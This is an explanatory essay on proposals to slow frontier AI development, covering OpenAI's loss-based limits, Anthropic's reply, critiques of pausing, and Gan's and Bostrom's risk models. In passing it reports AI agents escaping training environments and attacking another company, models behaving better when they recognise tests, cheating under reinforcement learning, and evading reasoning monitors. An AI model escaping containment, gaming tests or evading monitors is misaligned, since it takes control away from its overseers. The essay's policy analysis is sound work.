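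OpenAI measures loss on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, or a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

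Companies may reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects monitors that read a model's written reasoning to become less reliable, so he suggests a successor to them as one possible milestone. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this a company position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative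 to people. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow".

The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to companies that exceed it.

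Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit unless developers dealt with three drawbacks.

The first is that loss doesn't register what a model learns after pretraining, when reinforcement learning (the graded practice on tasks) can add a great deal of ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces some of Kaplan's evidence, which compares the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities:

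| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. That seems plausible, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and a model can sometimes score well by cheating.

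The companies' numbers are also hard to compare. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so Kaplan would compare only how fast the losses fall. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its perplexity per token look lower. Developers could fix that by measuring loss per character, but they would still need a common test text, kept secret so that no one could train on it. An independent evaluator could perhaps hold the text.

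Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last comes closest to what Amodei and Pachocki fear, but it is probably the hardest to measure, because a company would have to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI. Loss is easier to measure because a company can calculate it from a file of text.

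### Pausing on a condition

OpenAI's limits amount to a series of conditional pauses. A company would stop at each limit and could continue only after reaching the agreed milestone. The testing scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* works similarly, and so does Amodei's fifth principle, which would be legally binding.

People can accept this kind of pause without agreeing on how likely disaster is, which makes it easier to negotiate. Someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary should expect the warning sign never to appear, so they give up little by promising to stop if it does. The pause also addresses Amodei's old question about what to do with the time. A company can wait out a six-month pause, but if the pause ends only when monitoring improves, the company has to improve monitoring before it can train its next model.

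But the condition has to depend on something people can measure reliably. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Pretraining loss is probably harder for a model to fake, but it misses much of what makes a model capable, as Kaplan's figures show. A condition based on both test results and pretraining loss would be safer than one based on either alone.

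Where developers set the first limit matters just as much. If they set it at the level of today's best models, OpenAI's proposal would come close to Toby Ord's moratorium, because all further progress would have to wait for proof of better safeguards. If they set it far above that level, they could carry on as before for years.

### The reply that the race goes on

In September, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants a halt, compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Amodei was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 50, but Häggström wanted him to stop the car. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50.

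He supposes that AI will need six more generations to reach the level he fears, an assumption he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Under the law Amodei proposes, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, near the low end of the year or two he hoped for in September. Both delays would be shorter in practice because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

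Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the wait. Amodei says Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which its safety practices attract employees and customers and rival companies copy them. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have that influence, which encourages everyone else to go faster. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether AI companies should police themselves at all, when Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

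The companies answer that no lab can leave the race on its own. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and calls even a six-week delay "very substantial". Altman and Brockman say that in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". They want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. They also say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

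This explains fairly well why Anthropic waits only 14 days, but not why a law that bound all its American rivals should require no more than 90. To justify that limit, Amodei has to rely on the benefits of AI, his confidence that companies can build it safely, and the danger that China would catch up. He estimates that the United States is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Six waits of the length he proposes could use up that lead, so even his version of a slowdown may eventually need China to slow down too.

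## The case against slowing down

Many people would oppose slowing down even if China agreed to do the same. Critics often cite the fear of losing to China, but they also have other reasons, which sometimes conflict. Some think AI is no more dangerous than earlier technologies. Others do fear a catastrophe, but think that campaigning for a pause makes one more likely.

### AI as an ordinary technology

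In a 2023 letter to his readers, *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng summed up why he and Yann LeCun opposed the six-month pause. They thought its supporters exaggerated the danger. They also argued that only governments could enforce a pause, and that doing so would hurt competition and innovation. And they thought six months would make little difference on a "decades-long journey" to AI that matches people. Amodei, who now wants a slowdown, still agrees that a pause would have achieved little in 2023. But the decades-long timeline now looks doubtful. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to train its own successors without human help as early as the summer of 2027.

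More recent critics rely less on arguments about timing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't claiming that AI's effects will be small. They object to treating AI like a separate species with a will of its own, which they think both utopians and doomsayers do. If they are right, people can manage AI much as they managed electricity, through safety codes and inspectors, without stopping its development.

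In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) thinks AI is already causing "widespread and multiplying" problems, none of which involves "a digital demon that kills us all". David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises President Trump, is less worried. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in September (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

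The best reply to the comparison with electricity is the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which AI agents escaped from a laboratory and attacked another company. They pursued a goal nobody wanted them to pursue, in a way nobody had planned, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's critics mean when they call AI a separate species. Still, the agents did little damage, and a sceptic can call the incident a security failure of the kind companies learn to prevent. The incident makes it hard to say that AI is just another tool, but it doesn't show that AI is likely to kill everyone. Ord's argument for a halt doesn't depend on that likelihood. On his figures, a sceptic would have to be far more than 99% sure that AI won't kill everyone to reject a halt.

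### Economic growth

Other opponents expect AI to be anything but ordinary. They point out that people who want a pause often describe themselves as friends of technology who make a single exception. The exception is small today. But simple growth models predict that AI capable of replacing human labour would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one that grows by 20% doubles in less than four. Nearly all new technology and nearly every rise in living standards would then come from AI, so halting AI would mean halting growth itself. On this view, a pause today resembles a pause on electricity in 1880, when nobody could have listed the inventions that would depend on it. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument about the lives that delay would cost.)

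Some people who would accept a slowdown reply that growth would pass 5% a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because businesses would still be learning to use it, especially in robots. That may be too hopeful, since training robots takes a lot of computation and a limit on chips would slow that too. But they do point out a weakness in the comparison with electricity. Most proposals would stop people from building stronger models but let them keep the ones they have. Even MIRI's draft agreement, one of the strictest, exempts AI for purposes such as drug discovery. A closer comparison would be letting everyone in 1880 use electricity but forbidding larger power stations. That would still have been very expensive, but the damage would have taken longer to appear.

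The growth argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is a normal technology. To make the economy grow by 20% a year, AI would have to do almost any job a person can do, including AI research, and that is much the same AI that people fear losing control of. If AI turns out to be more like the internet, it's easier to believe it's safe, but a delay would also sacrifice much less growth.

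Lost growth is still a good argument against long halts. If progress resumes afterwards, a two-year delay postpones the growth by two years, but a halt of several decades could leave two generations much poorer than they needed to be. Some opponents doubt that progress would resume at all. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI depends on the momentum of investment, so even a short pause would probably bring a long slump.

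### Leicht's case against campaigning for a pause

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that a pause is "bad policy and worse politics", and that even people who care about catastrophic risk above everything else should oppose it.

He was responding to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced the week before. It would impose a moratorium on building data centres. Companies could still train models in the data centres they already have, but frontier AI needs more computing power with each generation, so Leicht expects that the bill would crash the AI market and stop the progress that depends on it.

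He would regret that because he thinks the world has been lucky. Progress requires huge data centres, which limits its speed and leaves governments with few companies to watch. Those companies are private and compete, so neither a state nor a monopolist controls the technology. Democracies also control most of the supply chain. If a pause broke up this arrangement, the industry might re-form later under worse conditions.

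A pause appeals to both the populist left and right, but it may struggle to pass Congress. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the bill. However, Leicht notes that earlier ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, have had little success, and a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even if the alliance won, the people worried about catastrophe would have little say over the details, because the groups worried about jobs, wealth and the environment have bigger lobbies. Politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries, and a treaty would take much longer. Leicht therefore expects that they would pass a national halt and promise to arrange the treaty later.

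He considers this the worst outcome. Money, talent and computing power would move abroad, and AI development would restart where American voters have no influence over it. The bill restricts chip exports to prevent this, but Leicht objects that supply chains can move and that other countries could pool the chips they already own.

A failed attempt to pass a moratorium would also do harm. Politicians can easily make themselves look friendly to technology by condemning it, and according to Leicht, moderate Democrats were calling it "idiocy" and "China First" within hours. Campaigners often answer that radicals make moderates look reasonable, which political scientists call the radical flank effect. Leicht replies that the effect requires moderates who share the radicals' aims, and he couldn't find any. A moderate who borrowed from Sanders would adopt the fear of unemployment but not the fear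 of extinction.

He would have governments act in three steps. They would first require transparency and safety reporting, protect whistleblowers, and hire people who can understand what the companies report. Next, they would build a closely supervised market for independent assessment of AI companies. Finally, they would pass narrow laws to fix the problems the assessors had found.

Later events support part of this argument. In September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). But the moderates who had been missing have since emerged, which is how the radical flank effect is supposed to work. Amodei and Altman now ask for milder limits on the same technology, partly for the same reasons, and Amodei does so while rejecting a pause.

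There is also little sign that the moratorium bill has ruined the prospects of milder rules. In July a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal oversight of frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues report that by 20 November, Representative Lori Trahan had released a new version that treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs. The July incident probably did more to advance these proposals than Sanders did, and none of them is law yet. Leicht could still be right if the moratorium becomes an election issue.

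His timetable is harder to defend. He thinks his plan could be in place "within months to years". The narrow laws in his third step would come too late if AI starts training its successors next summer, though the order of his steps makes sense if progress is slower. His first two steps already overlap with the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators that Amodei wants.

Another worry is that campaigners could start the race they are trying to prevent. A government persuaded that AI will decide the future might try to build it for its military, as American governments have done with other powerful technologies. PauseAI's founder answers that ChatGPT had already made AI's power obvious to everyone. Whatever the risk was in 2022, it seems unlikely that any major government still needs campaigners to convince it that AI matters.

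### Delay without a purpose

Slowing AI development doesn't by itself make anyone more careful. A government that doesn't understand AI today may understand it no better in three years, and a company can spend a pause preparing its next training run. Some critics therefore complain that campaigners want to "buy time" but can't say what would make decisions wiser afterwards.

Most campaigners would answer that they want the time for alignment research, which accumulates in a way that political wisdom may not. If a researcher works out how to detect deception in a model this year, others can use the method next year. This explains how a pause could help, but not how long it would need to last. Some of the people who worry most about AI doubt that even a hundred years of such research would be enough.

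OpenAI provided a small test when it paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July incident and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, it was using the time to introduce stricter test environments and closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning and actions. The pause led to more care because OpenAI had a definite problem to fix before it could continue. That doesn't seem to have been enough, since OpenAI had to pause again in September after another escape.

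The objection is therefore stronger against a pause with a fixed end date than against a conditional one. A condition gives developers a reason to do the work, but the work may still fail.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to protect itself. Sacks has accused Anthropic of it for more than a year. In October 2025, he described the company's approach as "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025). The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owns a share of Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys".

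The simplest version of the charge is that compliance costs hurt small companies more than large ones. If a compulsory audit cost $10 million, Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, could easily pay for it, but the expense could bankrupt a startup. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that when Amodei published his plan for legislation in November, Sacks called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Other conservatives were unenthusiastic too. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote in National Review that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

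Sacks also suspects a cartel. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop their products, and in September Amodei asked the government for help with this. Sacks answered that the companies could slow down whenever they liked. In a post quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he wrote that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves "not to build it". He would rely on product liability to discipline them, making companies pay for the harm their products cause.

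In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. He also noted that Amodei's September essay proposed audits, which cost a big company relatively little, but not liability, which could cost it a great deal. He disclosed at the end of the column that Anthropic's model Claude had written nearly all of it.

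Amodei has answered much of this. He says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting companies with low revenue or low spending on training. His November outline covers only companies at or near the frontier. It would leave existing liability law in place, but he doesn't think liability is enough. Mowshowitz agrees, because "the incentives do not line up". A court can act only after the harm, and it can't collect more money than the company has, so liability won't do much to deter a small developer from a gamble that could cost the world hundreds of billions of dollars.

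The exemptions mostly refute the argument about startups, as long as Congress keeps them. A startup that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually have to pay for audits, but paying for chips would be a bigger problem. Kahn also points out that big restaurant chains comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The drawback of the exemptions is that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

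The suspicion of a cartel is harder to dismiss, because companies that agree to limit their speed protect each other from being overtaken. But a leading company that only wanted protection probably wouldn't ask for Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, which would bind the companies with the strongest models first and could let competitors catch up. As for a voluntary slowdown, the labs promised to police themselves in an accord they signed at the White House on 29 September, but two months later VandeHei and Allen saw "no real enforcement".

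Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. He asks who would pay the evaluators inside Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. Evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there, and those who earned as much would depend on the company's investors. The arrangement reminds Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He argues that supervisors inside banks can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose enormous fines. Amodei's November plan would also make evaluators compulsory, but a law would still have to prevent the companies from controlling their pay. If capture is the danger, tougher public enforcement may be a better remedy than no rules.

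### The power to enforce a slowdown

Tougher enforcement alarms people who distrust the state more than they distrust Anthropic. In The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), Geoffrey Douglas objects that under Amodei's proposed rules, regulators could stop a company from using a new model even internally, without showing that it posed an imminent danger. He doubts that officials would recognise a safe model better than its builders, and quotes Amodei's admission that "we still only understand a tiny fraction" of what happens inside these systems. Amodei compares his rules to those for aircraft and medicines, but Douglas replies that regulators in those fields have decades of evidence about crashes and side effects.

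In an August post quoted by Kahn, Sacks argued more broadly that Amodei wants to keep frontier AI in a few hands because it is so powerful, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". The policy writer Dean W. Ball worries about a full halt. Leicht credits him with arguing that a pause by the United States alone would have "unconscionable consequences" for citizens' rights and liberties.

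Douglas's quotation can also support the other side. If the builders understand so little about their models, they can't know that the models are safe either. A regulator can demand evidence, and refuse permission when the evidence is poor, without understanding a model better than the company does. Douglas is right, though, that an agency without reliable tests would sometimes block harmless models and approve dangerous ones, and today's tests are not very reliable.

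LawAI, a legal research group, draws a lesson about the abuse of power from the summer of 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. Apparently caught by surprise, the government improvised with legal powers not designed for frontier AI, and it gave Anthropic no due process. LawAI concludes that Congress should legislate as soon as possible. A frightened government will use whatever powers it has, and a proper law could at least limit those powers and let the company appeal. This is a good answer to Douglas, because Amodei's plan would apply to a few very large companies that can afford lawyers.

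Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, goes further and argues that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom. People keep their rights partly because power is spread fairly evenly, and even the most powerful person isn't far ahead of the tenth most powerful. A superintelligence could put its controllers so far ahead that everyone else would have only the liberties they allowed. Dickens, who wants a pause, considers whether giving everyone a personal AI could keep power balanced. He thinks it might, but that this wouldn't happen by itself, and that spreading powerful AI would raise the risk of a catastrophe caused by competition.

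His comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Everyone else would be accepting guaranteed surveillance to avoid a tyranny that might never come, and the surveillance would have to expand as better algorithms made it possible to build dangerous AI on smaller computers. MIRI's draft would restrict research to try to prevent this, but governments would then decide what computer scientists may study, possibly for decades.

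## What extra time buys and what it costs

Any slowdown raises the question Amodei asked about the 2023 pause: what would anyone do with the extra time? He now answers that researchers could work on alignment and the public would have longer to decide how it wants people to use AI. In his November essay, he also objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

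If he is right, a delay is worth about as much as the safety work people do during it. But during the delay, people also keep running AI systems that may already be dangerous, and some people die of diseases that better AI might have cured. In 2026 an economist, Li Gan, and a philosopher, Nick Bostrom, each tried to quantify this trade-off. Their results depend heavily on how fast safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

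### Gan's hazard formula

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, looks at a leading lab during one stretch of AI development. It starts when AI can do all of a software engineer's work and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The catastrophe Gan has in mind is an irreversible loss of human control. At any moment,

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

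The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened already. The symbols have these meanings:

- *F* is the capability of the lab's best AI, from 0 at the start of the stretch to 1 at the end.
- *h(F)* is the state hazard, the monthly danger of simply running AI at that level.
- *k(F)* is the step hazard, the danger of training something stronger whose properties nobody knows yet. It comes with each unit of capability gained, so Gan multiplies it by the speed, which is the capability gained per month.
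- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising *S* by 0.69 halves the hazard from every AI the lab runs or builds afterwards.

In this model, extra time helps only if people learn something during it. Slowing down doesn't by itself reduce the total step hazard, because the lab still has to take every step. State hazard builds up with time, so a slower lab accumulates more of it. In Gan's scenario, step hazard and state hazard each make up half the danger at full speed. If the lab took twice as long to reach each level and knew no more about safety when it got there, the overall risk would rise from 75% to about 88%.

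Gan calculates the overall risk by adding up the hazard over the whole period. If the total is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a total of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. Full-speed development takes 18 months and has a total of about 1.39, which gives the 75%.

Now suppose the lab stops making its AI stronger for the first twelve months but continues its usual safety research, then develops its AI as it would have without the pause. *S* rises by about 1.03 during the pause, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

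| | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no pause | 1.39 | 75% |
| Development after the pause (1.39 × 0.36) | 0.49 | 39% |
| The year of waiting | 0.02 | 2% |
| Waiting and development together | 0.51 | 40% |

Waiting adds very little because AI at the start of the stretch is not very dangerous in this scenario.

Gan took both risk percentages from the AI Futures Project, which judged that full-speed development carries a 75% risk and that government caps on each company's risk would lower it to about 40%. Gan treated the caps as a one-year pause and worked out how productive safety research would have to be to give the 40%: each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Because both percentages were inputs, the calculation is not evidence that a one-year pause nearly halves the risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, which applies the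 same formula to a pause by two rival countries, Gan (2026) says explicitly that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

Many people would also start from a much lower estimate of the risk. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%.

The formula is more useful for comparing ways of spending a pause. In the same scenario, the outcome of the twelve months depends on what the lab does with its compute:

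| Use of the twelve months | Speed of learning | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| All compute goes to customers | Half the usual | 57% |
| Safety research continues as usual | Usual | 40% |
| Compute for capability research moves to safety | 2.16 times the usual | 15% |

Even these differences rest on guesses. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab also learns from watching the AI it already runs. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so a lab that put all its chips into safety research, 20 times the usual amount, would learn only 2.74 times as fast. Still, the order of the rows seems right. A pause that lets companies keep selling their products and requires nothing else of them would waste much of the time.

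### When delay does harm

By Gan's test, another month of waiting is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained that month, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of waiting for that month. At the start of the scenario, the difference is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so waiting is easily worthwhile. At that rate of learning, it remains worthwhile as long as the hazard ahead is at least 12 times the hazard of waiting for a month. If research were half as productive, the hazard ahead would have to be at least 23 times the hazard of waiting for a month.

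A pause can fail if safety research progresses slowly. If the research were a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, a one-year pause would lower the risk only from 75% to 72%. If nobody learned anything, the pause would raise the risk to 76%.

A pause can also fail because it comes too late. In the 18-month scenario, a pause that continues the usual safety research stops being worthwhile after about 16 months. By then, just running the AI is dangerous, and much of the danger that new knowledge could have prevented has passed. Moving compute from capability research to safety postpones this point by less than a month. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, so a government that waited for unmistakable signs of trouble might have very little time left for a pause to help.

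Amodei's warning that misaligned agents could do far more damage within a year suggests pausing early for the same reason. If he is right, the state hazard is fairly low now and could soon be much higher, so it would be better to pause now than a year from now.

The argument for pausing later is that safety researchers learn more from stronger AI. Amodei relies on it when he says a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Gan tests it with a year-long pause in which capability compute moves to safety. If safety research became three times as productive over the period studied, the best time to pause would still be the beginning, because safety knowledge gained early lowers the risk of everything that follows. The best time moves to the ninth month only if, in addition, half of the early knowledge stops being useful as AI advances. Even then, waiting for the ninth month lowers the final risk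 only from 30% to 27%.

Governments may be unable to both control the danger and keep their lead. The AI Futures Project suggests capping the risk from each company at, for example, 1% a month, and estimates that a leading country could halt for about a year before its closest rival caught up. Gan asks whether a government could promise both a cap and a limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, a cap of about 1.6% a month per company requires the danger from the most advanced AI to fall almost 60-fold. That takes at least 17 months at the assumed rate of learning, even if every chip is used for safety work. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can satisfy both limits.

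Customers would also lose value from the delay. In Gan's main example, the lab first puts all its compute into safety research, then develops AI as it would have without the delay. In the version with the smallest loss, the lab spends seven and a half months on safety, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have had from AI over five years. If safety research turns out to be only 0.69 times as productive, the lab has to spend a year on it and then put most of its compute into safety while it develops stronger AI. Customers then lose 13% of the five-year value, including all of the value from the first two years, and an 8% risk of catastrophe remains.

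### Whether a year or two is enough

Amodei believes that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks researchers need, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement.

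Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as enough. In Gan's scenario, one year of ordinary safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, a large reduction that still leaves a risk hardly anyone would accept. Getting it down to 5% would take almost four years at the usual level of safety research, or about 19 months if the lab moved its capability compute to safety. Those figures assume the rate of 8.3% a month. If the true rate is half that, the lab would need about three and a half years even after moving its capability compute to safety. At the usual level of safety research, it would never get the risk down to 5%, because the danger of waiting alone would add up to slightly more than that.

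There isn't much evidence about how quickly companies are learning to make AI safer. OpenAI's safety work after the July incident didn't prevent another escape in September, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents show that companies had not solved the fairly basic problem of keeping an AI system inside a test. They are weaker evidence about the rate of learning, because the systems were also becoming more capable. A better measure would be whether a given kind of failure becomes rarer from one generation of systems to the next.

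Some safety knowledge also seems to go out of date. For example, Pachocki has doubts about the future of monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In Gan's model, if half of what researchers learn at the beginning no longer applies by the end, the most productive kind of one-year pause leaves a risk of 31% rather than 15%.

Lifland's position is therefore safer for anyone who wants the risk to be very small. Amodei could be right that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, but they would need to learn it unusually fast, and it would have to remain true of much stronger AI.

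### Bostrom's surgery

Gan counts the services customers lose during a delay but not the people who die. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a superintelligence might be able to save people like them. His conclusion surprised many of his readers because he has spent much of his career warning about human extinction.

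Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison some people who want a halt make. Someone with severe heart disease might sensibly accept a high chance of dying in surgery. They might also delay the operation to wait for a better surgeon, but not for so long that the disease killed them first.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, and a person who faced it forever would live for 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years to live, on average, when

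(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom says in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong that he picked the 1,400-year figure "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy could rise even if the risk were high. The calculation doesn't count against most of the proposals in this debate, because few people want to give up superintelligence forever. Even Ord's moratorium would end if people could show that superintelligence was safe and most of the world wanted it.

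In Bostrom's next model, people can wait. Each year, safety research removes some percentage of the remaining risk, but 2.5% of people die. If the risk is 20% today and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting another year lowers it by two percentage points. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying that year and missing an 80% chance of a very long life, which is a loss of two points. The gain and the loss are about equal, so the best time to launch is only eight months away. If the risk starts at 50%, a year of the same research lowers it by five points, while the loss from deaths is only a little more than one point. The best time to launch is then over nine years away, when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

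The best waiting times for a range of assumptions are as follows:

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
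| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety research is slow but not hopeless. If research is fast, it soon provides most of the safety people can get. If it is very slow, most people alive today would die before it made much difference.

Bostrom's model, however, overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Bostrom gets the average remaining lifetime right but spreads the deaths evenly over time, although half the people alive are younger than their early thirties and most of them will not die for decades. In the first few years of a delay, therefore, about a third as many people would die as he assumes. With the real death rate,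 someone who faced a 20% risk and expected research to remove a tenth of it each year would do best to wait several years, instead of the eight months the model implies.

Bostrom's model doesn't always favour speed, even as it stands. Gan's rate of learning amounts to removing about 64% of the hazard each year. In the model, someone who accepted that rate and a 75% risk today would want to wait between three and four years. That is longer than the delay Amodei is asking for, even without counting future generations.

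### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom then adds assumptions about what people value, but they don't change the general picture much. Without them, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year. In that case, the best wait rises to 11.3 years if people value benefits 3% less for each year of delay. It drops to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, and rises again to 8.4 years if an extra year matters less to people who already expect to live for centuries.

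A different assumption about the pace of safety research changes the result a good deal. Bostrom expects slow progress until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, exists. He then expects a burst of progress, because researchers could examine the real system and get its help. In his scenarios, research removes 70% of the risk a year for the first three or four months after AGI arrives and 25% a year for the following year. After that, the rate falls to 5 or 10% a year, and eventually to 2%.

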